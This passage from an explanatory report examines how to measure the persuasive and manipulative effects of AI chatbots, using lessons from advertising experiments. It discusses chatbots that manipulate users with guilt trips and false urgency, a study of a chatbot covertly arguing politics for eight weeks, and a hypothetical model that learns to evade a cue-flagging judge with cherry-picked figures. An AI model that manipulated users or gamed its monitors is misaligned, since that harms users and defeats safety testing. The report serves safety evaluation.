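Pooled experiments are much less informative about any one campaign than about the average. The middle 90% of the estimates ran from a 9% fall to an 83% rise, and an advertiser can't tell how much of its own result is luck. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model has the same difficulty, because that model could be an exception even if a hundred pooled studies showed that manipulative cues make models slightly more persuasive on average.

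Pooling is possible on a small scale within the policy studies. The comparisons for strengthened and flipped beliefs involve different people, since nobody could be scored for both. Weighting each comparison by its precision gives a combined advantage for explicit steering of about 2 points, with an interval from roughly −2 to +6. This average is crude because the two outcomes measure different kinds of change. It makes it look a little less likely that the instruction was harmful or useless than the results for strengthened beliefs alone would suggest, but it can't rule out either.

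Advertisers can also get large samples by experimenting on ordinary customers. Google made these experiments cheaper by recording when someone in the control group would have seen an ad, so the advertiser didn't have to pay for a substitute. According to Gordon and colleagues, this cut the cost to about a tenth. AI companies also have enough users for very large experiments, but it would be hard to justify giving some users a deliberately manipulative chatbot without their knowledge.

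### Testing for equivalence

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that two chatbots are equally persuasive and look for evidence against that assumption. In an equivalence test, they instead assume that the difference is at least as large as some margin that would matter, and they can claim equivalence only if the data rule out differences that large in both directions.

Researchers choose the margin before the study and then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because the procedure runs two one-sided tests, one at each end, each with a 5% error rate.) For strengthened beliefs in the policy studies, the 90% interval runs from −3.4 to +5.6 points. The two versions of the chatbot would fail the test with a margin of 5 points, so nobody could claim that they were equally persuasive, but they would pass with a margin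 of 6. Because the margin can change the result, researchers shouldn't choose it after seeing the data.

Equivalence tests need large samples too. If the two versions were equally persuasive, researchers would need about 1,700 eligible people per group for an 80% chance of showing that their effects differ by less than 5 points. They would need about 10,600 per group for a margin of 2 points and about 42,000 for 1 point. The advantage of an equivalence test is that a study with too few people fails to establish equivalence, whereas an ordinary test's failure to find a difference can be mistaken for equivalence.

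A safety tester may care only about whether manipulative instructions make a chatbot more persuasive, since making it less persuasive poses no danger. She could then check only whether the upper end of the interval is below the margin. The policy result would still fail with a margin of 5 points, because its upper end is 5.6. This one-sided test needs somewhat fewer people, about 1,200 per group for that margin.

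Naqvi and colleagues advise researchers to plan around the smallest difference that would matter for their decision. For a chatbot, that difference depends on what it is persuading people to do and how many people use it, so researchers can't derive the margin from statistics. A 2-point margin might be acceptable for a chatbot that recommends films to a few thousand people, but for one that discusses an election with ten million, it would allow an extra 200,000 people to be swayed.

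## How credit goes to the wrong cause

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct a comparison between the wrong groups. Such comparisons often tempt advertisers, who have detailed records of who clicked an ad and who later bought something, because using those records is cheaper than withholding ads from a control group. This can lead to an attribution error, in which someone credits an outcome to a contact that came before it but didn't cause it, or overlooks a contact that did. Researchers can make the same mistake when they look for manipulative cues in transcripts and then check which users changed their minds.

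### The last click

Suppose a man has already decided to buy running shoes. An ad for them appears in his feed, and he clicks it because that is the quickest way to the shop. Under last-click attribution, the most common rule in the industry, the advertiser credits a sale to the last ad the buyer clicked within a set period, often seven days, so this ad gets full credit for a sale that would have happened without it.

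The rule also misses sales that ads did cause. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) describes an experiment with a large North American retailer in which 93% of the extra sales were in physical shops. An estimated 78% of the effect came from people who saw the online ads but never clicked on them. Other rules divide the credit, for example by giving 40% each to the first and last ads and 20% to those in between. But no way of dividing the credit shows whether the sale would have happened without the ads.

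A more careful advertiser might compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't. In 2011, Lewis, Rao and Reiley reported three experiments that show how misleading this comparison can be. In the first, people who saw a brand's one-day campaign on Yahoo searched for terms related to the brand about twice as often that day as on the days around it. But a control group that saw an unrelated ad had almost the same spike. The campaign itself increased searches by 5.1%.

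The researchers call this activity bias. People have to be online to see an ad, and on days when they are online a lot, they do more of everything, including searching and shopping. In the second experiment, people who watched a video promoting Yahoo visited Yahoo's sites more than usual that day, but so did people who watched a political ad instead. In the third, many more people than usual opened an account with a competitor of the advertiser on the day they saw the ad, though the ad had hardly any effect on these sign-ups.

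Long conversations with a chatbot could produce a similar bias. They give the model more chances to use a guilt trip and the user more arguments to consider. Guilt trips could then correlate with changes of mind even if they influenced nobody.

The error can even reverse the sign of an effect. In the retailer's experiment, the ads appeared to raise sales by nearly 5%, although this simple estimate was not statistically significant. When the researchers temporarily ignored the control group and compared customers who had seen the ads with those who hadn't, the ads appeared to reduce sales by three times as much. People who spent more time on Yahoo tended to buy less from this retailer whether or not they saw its ads.

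### Five thousand facts about each user

An advertiser with enough information about its customers could perhaps correct for such differences. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested this in *Close Enough?* with 663 Facebook experiments, each comparing a test group with a control group and typically involving about 7 million users. Most experiments recorded several outcomes, such as page views and purchases, so there were 1,673 effects to estimate.

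They first measured each effect using the control group. They then set the control group aside and tried to get the same answer by comparing users in the test group who had seen the ad with the roughly 23% who hadn't. To make these users comparable, they used more than 5,000 pieces of information, including age, interests, earlier purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how each user would respond to the ad.

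They tried two methods. Matching estimates each user's chance of seeing the ad and compares users with similar chances. Double machine learning also predicts who will buy, and uses both predictions to correct the comparison. The next table gives the median increase in each outcome, as a percentage of what users who saw the ads would have done without them.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
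|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually came closer to the truth than a raw comparison, but not close enough to be useful. Even the better one, double machine learning, gave estimates that differed significantly from the experimental results for about 75% of the effects.

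Most of the estimates were too high, but an advertiser couldn't correct them by dividing them all by three. The ads had increased one group of final steps by about 4%, yet the median estimate from double machine learning was a 7% fall. In their 2020 review, Gordon and colleagues describe the same problem in an earlier analysis of 15 Facebook experiments, where most estimates were too high, some were too low, and the researchers couldn't predict which.

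Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the statistical methods. Facebook holds an auction whenever it has space for an ad, and it constantly updates its predictions about who will respond. To work out why one user saw an ad and another didn't, the researchers would need details of each auction, which platforms generally don't keep.

### Pressing the people who resist

A chatbot may choose whom to pressure, much as Facebook chooses whom to show an ad. It has little reason to press a user who seems to agree, but it may try guilt or a false deadline on one who objects. Pressure would then be associated with failure to persuade, even if it made the users who received it more likely to agree.

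Suppose a chatbot talks with 1,000 people who are open to persuasion and 1,000 who are resistant. It presses 20% of the open people and 80% of the resistant ones. Without pressure, 60% of the open people and 20% of the resistant ones would change their minds, and pressure raises each rate by 10 percentage points.

| | Changed their minds when pressed | Changed their minds when not pressed |
|---|---|---|
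| Open people | 140 of 200 (70%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Resistant people | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Everyone | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |

Pressure helps with both kinds of people, yet those who were pressed changed their minds less often overall, because most of them were resistant to begin with. The size of the error follows from a simple formula:

*observed difference = true effect − (extra share of resistant people among the pressed × gap between open and resistant people)*

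Here 80% of the pressed people are resistant, compared with 20% of the others, and resistant people are 40 points less likely than open people to change their minds. Pressure adds 10 points, so the observed difference is 10 − 0.6 × 40, or −14 points. If the chatbot were less selective and pressed 37.5% of the open people and 62.5% of the resistant ones, 45% of both the pressed and the unpressed would change their minds, and a researcher might conclude that pressure does nothing.

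A chatbot could instead put pressure mainly on people who are nearly convinced. If it pressed 80% of the open people and 20% of the resistant ones, 62% of the pressed group would change their minds, compared with 28% of the rest. The true effect would still be 10 points, but it would look like 34. These habits could explain why Akbulut and colleagues found that some cues were associated with less belief change and others with more.

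A researcher who knew exactly who was resistant could compare pressed and unpressed people within each group and find that pressure raises persuasion by 10 points. In practice, she would have to guess from their starting opinions and what they wrote. Suppose she classifies 80% of each group correctly. Among the people she labels resistant, 32% of the pressed and 40% of the unpressed change their minds, and among those she labels open, 50% and 58% do. Pressure still seems to reduce persuasion by about 8 points in both groups, so a fairly good measure of resistance removes only about a quarter of the error.

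Researchers with access to the model have one advantage over Facebook's advertisers. A language model normally writes each reply from its input text and some random draws, so the full input contains every systematic reason it pressured a particular user. Researchers could have the model rewrite the same reply many times to see how often it used a guilt trip at that point. They could then compare users who had the same chance of receiving a guilt trip, some of whom got one and some of whom didn't.

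This comparison should work well where the model pressures users only some of the time. It can't help where the model always pressures them, because there are no unpressured users to compare them with. It also wouldn't show that the guilt trip itself made the difference, since two replies to the same message usually differ in other ways too.

### Changing one feature of a text

Choosing at random whom to press is the most reliable way to keep resistance from distorting the comparison. In the example, the chatbot would press about 500 people of each kind. Of those it pressed, 50% would change their minds, compared with 40% of the others, and the researcher would find the true effect.

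Researchers can't deliver pressure separately from the text that contains it. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), explain why this matters. Suppose researchers randomly show voters either an ad that attacks a candidate or one that doesn't. Random assignment makes the two groups of voters similar on average, so the experiment can measure the effect of the whole ad. But if the attack ad also contains more about policy, the experiment can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the policy content.

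Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles that used texts as treatments, published in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019. Their breakdown implies that in 29 of the articles, some other feature of the text could have caused the result. In 47, each condition had only one text, so the result might not hold for a different wording.

Language models make it easy to produce many texts but don't remove this problem. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that models learn which ideas go together in real writing, so telling a model to change one idea may change others too. In their main example, biographies of politicians with and without military experience also differ in education, family and length. A chatbot told to create urgency might also write shorter replies and leave out its usual caveats. If it became more persuasive,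 the reason could be the missing caveats rather than the urgency.

One remedy is to use many versions of each text, so that researchers can measure the texts' other features and adjust for them. Fong and Grimmer did this in an experiment on whether information about American legal commitments increased support for protesters in Hong Kong, and they found a substantial effect both times they ran it.

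Imai and Nakamura instead adjust for the other features using the model's internal representation of the text, the numbers from which it generates the words. This requires a model whose internals researchers can inspect. The feature must also be able to change while everything else that affects the reader stays the same. That is plausible for a line added to make someone feel guilty, but less so for a false promise, because removing the promise also removes a claim about what the person stands to gain.

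Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, search for the feature with the largest effect on the outcome instead of choosing one in advance. The search covers only features a writer could change without changing the subject. With chatbot replies, it could find a persuasive tactic that isn't on anyone's list of cues. It could also find clear writing, so someone would still have to judge whether the feature was manipulative.

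To test guilt trips directly, researchers could have the chatbot draft every reply as usual and toss a coin for each user to decide whether a second model adds a guilt trip. They would need many different guilt trips, and they would have to check that the additions didn't change the facts or arguments. They might also add a neutral sentence of the same length to the replies other users get. Because the first guilt trip may change the user's next answer, and the chatbot will respond to that answer, the experiment would measure the effect of the guilt trip together with everything that followed from it. That is probably what a safety tester wants to know.

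Shen and colleagues' software chose at random which tactics to offer the agent, so comparing conversations by the tactics offered would avoid the problem of resistant users. This comparison would dilute the effect, because the agent could ignore an offer and offering one tactic left less room for others.

### Turning a biased count into a good prediction

A tester who only wants to predict how persuasive a model is doesn't need to know which tactic caused which effect. A biased count can help with that prediction if the bias is consistent.

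Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) showed this with last-click counts in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*. They used 998 experiments on Facebook and Meta's other advertising channels, which measured 2,226 effects. For each effect, they calculated how many extra conversions the ads caused per dollar. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict this figure from things an advertiser can see without a control group, such as the campaign's budget, the share of users who converted and the last-click count. The trained model could estimate the effect of a campaign that had no control group.

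They judged the predictions by R², which compares the predictions' errors with the errors from predicting the average effect for every campaign. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average, and a negative score is worse. They calculated the trained models' scores on data not used in training.

| Prediction based on | R² |
|---|---|
| Last-click count, taken at face value | 0.19 |
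| Campaign settings and type of advertiser | 0.35 |
| The same, plus the share of users who converted | 0.46 |
| The same, plus the last-click count | 0.85 |
| All available information | 0.88 |

The last-click count was a poor estimate of a campaign's effect by itself, but adding it improved the model far more than adding anything else. Its main fault was that it overstated the effects by a third on average. It still put campaigns in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true effects.

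Last-click counts can rank campaigns correctly and still have a terrible R². Suppose three campaigns produce 1, 2 and 3 extra sales per dollar, and the last-click counts are 2, 4 and 6. The order is perfect, but the squared errors add up to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Predicting the average of 2 for every campaign gives squared errors of only 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so R² is 1 − 14/2, or −6. Halving the counts, a correction the advertiser can learn from experiments, raises R² to 1.

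Clicks can help predict an ad's effect even though they may not cause purchases. Perhaps people click because they are interested, and interested people are also the ones an ad can persuade to buy. Similarly, a high rate of guilt trips might help predict a chatbot's persuasiveness even if the guilt trips had no effect. For example, training a model hard to make sales might make it both more persuasive and more likely to use guilt trips.

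The improvement looks smaller when the advertiser only has to decide whether a campaign was good enough. Decisions based on last-click counts disagreed with those based on experiments for 12–20% of campaigns, compared with 8–12% for decisions based on the new method.

### What a version for chatbots would need

To do the same for chatbots, researchers would need many combinations of a model and a setting, such as one model discussing pensions under a given set of instructions. For each combination, they would run a controlled experiment with people. They would also record whatever they could easily measure from the transcripts, including the rate of each cue, the number of factual claims, the share of those claims that were false, and how often the model refused. Then they could train a predictor on some of the models and test it on the rest.

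One experiment, however large, can't establish how easily collected measures relate to the true effect, because it supplies only one example of that relationship. Gordon and colleagues reached an R² of 0.37 with 50 advertising results to learn from, 0.72 with 400 and 0.81 with 1,600. The numbers for chatbots could be quite different, but a few dozen experiments probably wouldn't be enough.

Each experiment must also be precise enough to learn from. Suppose again that beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the true effects of different chatbots and settings typically differ by about 5 points. With 100 people per group, the standard error of each measured effect would be 3.5 points, not much smaller than the differences the predictor must learn. With 400 people per group, it would be 1.8 points. Four hundred experiments of that size would need 320,000 participants, about four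 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues' three experiments in 2025. The total would be lower if several models that discussed the same topic at the same time shared a control group.

Experiments can turn a simple measure into a good predictor only if it already contains useful information. Last-click counts ranked campaigns well, but nobody has shown that counts of manipulative cues rank chatbots nearly as well by persuasiveness. If they don't, experiments could only reveal that the count is useless. The number of factual claims looks more promising for political opinions, since it accounted for most of the differences between groups of persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' later work.

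### What could break the prediction

A calibrated count is reliable only when new cases resemble those used to calibrate it. Gordon and colleagues' method had an R² of 0.87 for new campaigns by advertisers already in the training data, but 0.72 for unfamiliar advertisers. Training on other industries to predict the effects of travel ads lowered R² by 25 percentage points, and predicting across different years lowered it by 21. But moving from ads aimed at previous visitors to ads aimed at new customers lowered it by less than 1 point.

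A measure that is easy to collect can also mean different things in different settings. People scrolling through Facebook usually aren't looking for a product, so a click followed by a purchase suggests that the ad had some influence. Gordon and colleagues warn that this may not hold for search ads, since someone who searches for "ebay shoes" will probably buy shoes on eBay anyway. Likewise, an appeal to guilt might predict different outcomes in a chat about pensions and in a chat with an AI companion the user has known for months.

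Calibration also works poorly if effects are largest where the outcome would otherwise be lowest. Suppose support for one policy would be 30 without the chatbot, and the chatbot adds 20 points, while support for another would be 45, and the chatbot adds 5. Both end at 50, so you can't tell from the final ratings which conversation was more persuasive. Asking people for their opinions beforehand would help, and chatbot researchers could do this more easily than advertisers.

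New AI models cause a more serious difficulty, because they may be more persuasive than any model in the training data. Gordon and colleagues used a random forest, which predicts by averaging results it has already seen, so it can never predict an effect larger than the largest one in its training data. A safety tester who used it would underestimate any model with a larger effect, which is the kind she worries about most. Other methods can extrapolate, but not necessarily correctly.

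The prediction could also fail because developers train models to lower the count. Suppose experiments with many models show that belief change is typically 2 points, plus 0.3 points for each percentage point of replies that contain cues. A model with cues in 30% of its replies should then move people by 11 points. If its developer uses the judge that labels the cues to train that rate down to 5%, the formula predicts 3.5 points. If the model has stopped manipulating people, its effect may have fallen too. But it may have learned to replace guilt trips with cherry-picked figures that the judge doesn't flag, and still move people by 11 points.

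Automated advertising systems have a similar weakness. Lewis and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for conversions may show ads to people who were about to buy anyway. Its conversion count then rises while the number of sales the ads cause stays the same, so the old relation between the two no longer holds.

Developers could reduce this risk by testing with a judge that played no part in training, although a model trained against one judge may learn to avoid phrases that other judges would flag too. They would also need to keep running experiments with people, especially after training that targets manipulative cues. Someone other than the developer should choose at random which models and settings to test, because a developer who picked only its best-behaved models would make the calibration look more accurate than it was.

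## Why the same tactic works on some people and not others

Even an accurate estimate of a chatbot's average effect doesn't show whom it affected. The same average could come from a small change in everyone or a large change in a few people. Advertisers have a similar problem, because the effect of one more ad depends on who sees it, what it sells and where it appears.

### The customers eBay already had

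Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe experiments in which eBay switched off search engine ads. The ads shown to people who searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is already trying to reach the site, and without the ad she can click the free link instead.

eBay also stopped its Google search ads in some cities and kept them running in others. Sales in the cities without ads held up so well that, according to Gordon and colleagues' 2020 review, the return on the ads was −63%. In other words, eBay had been losing 63 cents of every dollar it spent on them.

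eBay's search ads increased purchases by new and infrequent customers when the search terms didn't include eBay's name. The ads didn't influence frequent customers, who accounted for most of the cost because they kept clicking on ads for a shop they already used.

An ad can be profitable with some customers and still lose money overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eBay pays $1 per click and gets 100 clicks. Regular customers make 80 of them and buy nothing extra. New or occasional customers make the other 20, and each of those clicks brings in $1.85 of extra profit. Overall, eBay spends $100 to earn $37, a return of −63%, but on new and occasional customers it spends $20 to earn the same $37, a return of 85%.

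The result also depended on eBay's position in the market. Gordon and colleagues describe a similar experiment at Edmunds.com, a car-shopping site that ranks lower in the free search results. When Edmunds stopped advertising on searches for its own name, it lost half the traffic those ads had brought. Many other retailers also have more to lose than eBay, because competitors can buy ads on their names and take their customers. After the eBay results became widely known, 11% of the firms in a position like eBay's stopped buying ads on their own names, apparently without running an experiment first.

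### The spread among 288 brands

The differences between products can be as large as those between customers. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the effect of television ads on sales for 288 American brands of packaged goods, using the same method for each. The median elasticity was 0.014, meaning that a 1% increase in advertising raised sales by 0.014%. Doubling a typical brand's advertising would therefore raise its sales by about 1%.

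The estimates varied widely around that median. For the top tenth of brands, doubling advertising would raise sales by more than 6%, and for the bottom tenth it would lower them by nearly 3%. Two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Product type didn't predict which brands had the larger effects.

Some of this spread is noise, since the most extreme estimates were the least precise. When Shapiro and colleagues kept only the brands with reasonably informative data, the gap between the top and bottom tenths shrank by half. Without a randomised control group, they relied on partly accidental differences in when and where ads ran, after allowing for the store, the season and national trends. A second method, which compared stores on either side of the borders between television markets, gave nearly the same distribution.

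Returns also differ between a brand's advertising as a whole and the last ads it buys. If brands keep 30% of the retail price as margin, about a third of them earned more from their advertising over the whole period than they spent on it. But only 12% would have lost money by skipping a typical week's ads, since people remember earlier ads for a while. So a brand can profit from advertising and still buy too much of it. Repeated guilt trips may likewise persuade someone overall, even if the last few add little.

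### Small differences between messages

For decades, researchers have compared two versions of a persuasive message, such as stories and statistics, strong threats and weak ones, or one-sided and two-sided arguments. Across 1,149 experiments on 30 such comparisons, the version that did better on average usually had only a small advantage, with a median correlation of 0.10 between version and persuasion. If half of all participants were persuaded, the better version would persuade about 55% of its group and the other about 45%.

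The version that is better on average also isn't reliably better from one study to the next. A prediction interval gives the range in which the effect in a new, similar study will probably fall, while a confidence interval gives the probable range of the average effect. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative effects. A typical one ran from −0.16 to 0.37. In the same example, the better version could lose 58% to 42% in the next study or win 68% to 32%.

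Looking only at a particular audience or type of message mostly doesn't make the results more consistent. Even when researchers narrowed the comparison by two conditions at once, such as humorous messages that use satire for an audience with little interest in the subject, 211 of 214 prediction intervals still included effects in both directions. A tactic may work consistently under some conditions, but they aren't the ones researchers usually record, such as the audience's sex.

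These experiments compare one message with another, so a small difference doesn't mean that persuasion fails. Both versions may work well.

### What campaigns and their advisers can predict

Most of those experiments used messages that researchers chose or wrote, but political campaigns have also tested their own ads during elections. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 such experiments from the 2018 and 2020 American elections, with 617 ads by 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. Most of the campaigns were Democratic or left-leaning. The researchers had every experiment the campaigns ran on one testing platform, so nobody could have left out the disappointing ones.

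In the 2018 races, the average ad moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points immediately after people watched it. The true effects of different ads had a standard deviation of 1.4 points (corrected from 1.5 in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*), so an ad one standard deviation above the average moved them by about 3.7 points, and an ad one below moved them by 0.9. In the 2020 presidential race, the average was 0.8 points and the standard deviation was 0.3. The effects would be much smaller in a real campaign, where people see the ads amid everything else, but choosing a good ad over a poor one could still decide a close election.

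Hewitt and colleagues then looked for features that made an ad work, including its tone, the emotions it appealed to, whether it gave facts and how pushy it was. They found limited evidence that any of these mattered. Features that went with larger effects in 2018 did not do so in similar races two years later. Together, the features accounted for between 0% and 39% of the variation in the ads' effects on voting intentions, depending on the election.

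The result for pushiness comes closest to testing manipulative cues, but it is weak evidence because the raters barely agreed on which ads were pushy. The reliability of a single rater's score was 0.22 for pushiness, compared with more than 0.8 for obvious features such as the speaker's gender. Ratings this noisy could hide a real effect, as could an unreliable judge of chatbot replies.

Experience doesn't seem to help people pick the best message either. For *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) gathered 172 written political messages and asked people who work in politics and members of the public which ones would persuade. Both groups did barely better than chance. Kalla concludes in AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* that practitioners have fairly poor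 intuitions about what persuades. The task may also have been close to impossible, since nobody can reliably rank messages whose effects differ by half a point.

Safety testers who decide which chatbot tactics to worry about may be equally bad at judging which ones work. For the Google DeepMind experiment, experts chose eight cues they saw as threats to people's ability to deliberate. That is a good reason to count the cues, but little evidence that they work.

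### India, the UK and the US

The results of the Google DeepMind experiment differed by subject, and there were also large differences between countries. Akbulut and colleagues compared India, the UK and the US in pairs, using two measures of belief and two of behaviour in each subject. Of the 24 comparisons involving India, 22 were statistically significant. The exceptions were both with the UK, for flipped beliefs about public policy and about finance. Between the UK and the US, 5 of 12 comparisons were significant.

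No country was more persuadable than the others on every measure. In public policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than British and American participants did, but they were more likely to sign the petition or ask for an adviser, and to commit money. A developer would therefore have ranked India as the least affected country in both subjects by measuring only beliefs, and as the most affected by measuring only actions.

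These comparisons combine people who talked to the chatbot with people who only read the cards, so they don't show that the chatbot itself had a different effect in India. Suppose 60% of Indian participants donate after talking to a chatbot and 50% after reading cards, while the British figures are 40% and 30%. The Indian participants donate more often, but the chatbot adds 10 percentage points in both countries. To find out whether it works better in one country, researchers have to compare these gaps rather than the overall donation rates.

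The tasks also differed. Each country had its own policies to discuss, and Indian participants chose between different funds than British and American participants did. Indians could donate a bonus of ₹180 (about $2), while Americans could donate $3. Indian crowd workers may also differ from other Indians in ways that British crowd workers don't differ from other Britons. The results are a good reason to test a chatbot in each country where people will use it, but we can't tell from them whether a tactic such as guilt-tripping works better in India than in Britain.

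### A vulnerable 2%

Differences within a country may matter more than those between countries, particularly if a few people are much easier to influence than everyone else. Suppose two chatbots promote a risky investment, and researchers measure how strongly users agree, from 0 to 100, that they should put their savings into it. Both chatbots use a manipulative cue in 2% of their replies, and both raise agreement by 2 points on average. Chatbot A raises every user's agreement by 2 points, while chatbot B raises it by 1 point for 98% of users and by 51 points for a vulnerable 2% (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 51 = 2).

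Now suppose that people invest if their agreement ends up above 50.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | 2% | 2% |
| Average change | 2 points | 2 points |
| Change among most users | 2 points | 1 point |
| Change among the vulnerable 2% | 2 points | 51 points |
| Who invests if everyone starts at 20 | nobody | the vulnerable 2% |
| Who invests if everyone starts at 49 | everyone | the vulnerable 2% |

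If everyone starts out sceptical, Model A does no financial damage, while Model B would lead 200,000 out of ten million users to risk their savings. If everyone starts out nearly convinced, Model A does far more damage than Model B, because its small effect is enough to persuade them all. So neither the cue rate nor the average effect shows how many people each chatbot would harm, or even which is more dangerous.

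The same cue rate can also result from very different behaviour. A rate of 2% could mean that every user gets a guilt trip in one reply out of fifty, or that one user in fifty gets a guilt trip in every reply and the others get none. A developer could distinguish these cases by counting cues per user. But those counts would not show whether a chatbot that uses the same cues on everyone affects only those who are lonely, grieving or deep in debt.

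An ordinary experiment would probably miss the difference between these two chatbots. If 1,000 participants talked to each, about 20 people in each group would belong to the vulnerable 2%. If changes in agreement otherwise had a standard deviation of 25 points, Model B's uneven effect would raise it only to about 26, too small an increase to distinguish from chance. The sample might also include no vulnerable people at all. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants through crowd-working platforms, and someone in a personal crisis may be less likely to sign up for paid studies. The researchers leave vulnerable groups to future work.

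The 51-point effect is deliberately extreme, and a more even effect would be less worrying. If vulnerable people moved by 4 points and everyone else by just under 2, the average would describe both groups fairly well. How unevenly real chatbots affect people is an open question.

### Looking for subgroups without fooling oneself

Researchers could look for vulnerable users by analysing the results separately by age, income, loneliness and so on. But anyone who checks enough subgroups will probably find one that looks vulnerable, even if the chatbot affects nobody. With 20 independent subgroups and the usual 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer could also search the subgroups for one in which its chatbot looks harmless.

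Preregistration removes much of this freedom. Before they see any data, the researchers publish which subgroups they will compare and how. They can then test two or three groups they have reason to worry about, and treat any other pattern as a hunch to check in a new experiment. If they want to test all 20, they can demand stronger evidence by lowering the error rate for each test from 5% to 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but requires about 1.9 times as many people for the same statistical power.

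Researchers need to test the difference between groups directly. Suppose a chatbot moves older people by 6 points and younger people by 3, with a standard error of 2.5 points for each estimate. The effect is statistically significant only for older people, but that doesn't show that only older people are vulnerable. The gap between the groups is 3 points with a standard error of about 3.5, so chance could easily produce it.

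Detecting a gap between a tactic's effects on two subgroups takes a large sample. When each subgroup makes up half of the participants, the standard error of the gap is twice that of the average effect. Detecting a gap as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a gap half that size takes sixteen times as many.

Researchers can study a small vulnerable minority more efficiently by recruiting its members directly. About 100 vulnerable people in each study group would be enough to detect a 10-point effect. If only 2% of the general population is vulnerable, researchers would have to recruit about 10,000 people in all to get that many. But recruiting directly requires knowing who is vulnerable, and the characteristics that surveys usually record may help as little here as they have in explaining which messages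 work.

It also means exposing the people most at risk to a chatbot that is trying to manipulate them. Researchers could reduce the danger by giving the chatbot a goal that is good for the participants, as Shen and colleagues did with some of their agents. For example, it could try to persuade people in debt to set aside a little money each month. If it influenced them much more than other participants, that would suggest it could also talk them into something harmful. It wouldn't prove this, because people may be more careful when the advice is bad for them.

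## What is seen outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk with a chatbot about an assigned subject. In everyday use, people choose their own subjects and may never give a chatbot an opening to argue about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this matters by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

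Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

### Why eight weeks did less than one conversation

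One possible reason is that the policy rarely came up. The 1-point shift is an average over all users, including those who never mentioned the policy. If 5% of users raised it and the chatbot moved each of them by 21 points, the average would be 0.05 × 21, or about 1 point. In that case, covert persuasion would be as powerful as open persuasion but less frequent. But the average could also be about 1 point if everyone discussed the policy and hardly anyone was persuaded.

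People may also have paid little attention. Someone who asks for help with a household budget may skim past a remark about tax. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't easily list thirty facts in favour of one side, which is roughly what the most persuasive models did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Some of the effect could have faded too, since an argument from the second week had six weeks to wear off. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. At that rate, a 21-point shift would still be 8 or 9 points a month later, so fading alone can't explain the drop to 1 point.

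The small effect is also uncertain. With three equal groups and no adjustment for people's starting opinions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations. The covert chatbot might have had no effect, or a third of the effect of the open conversation. Adjusting for starting opinions would narrow the interval.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. A model told to argue for one side moved people towards that side, but an ordinary, informative conversation with a politically leaning model had no detectable effect. The study was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter.

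Politics may be an unusually hard subject for a covert persuader, because people can use a chatbot for months without mentioning it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two shopping experiments in which 2,012 participants used either a search engine or a chatbot to pick an e-book they would receive. By contrast, everyone who talked to the chatbot in these experiments was already discussing the decision a seller would want to influence.

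### From reach to lasting influence

A simple formula separates the steps between a persuasive model and a change in public opinion:

*lasting influence = reach × attention × effect per conversation × persistence*

Reach is the number of people who come across the chatbot or an invitation to use it. Attention is the share of them who have a real conversation about the subject. The effect per conversation is the share of those people who change their minds, and persistence is the fraction of that change that remains when it matters, such as on election day. A typical experiment measures the effect per conversation, and sometimes persistence, but gets reach and attention by paying participants.

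Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated all four. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. The ads reached 8,253 users, of whom 73, or 0.88%, wrote at least two messages. In a separate survey experiment, a chatbot raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later, or 38% of the original effect. If a campaign showed the same ad to 130 million American adults, the result would be:

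*130 million × 0.88% × 13% × 38% ≈ 57,000 people*

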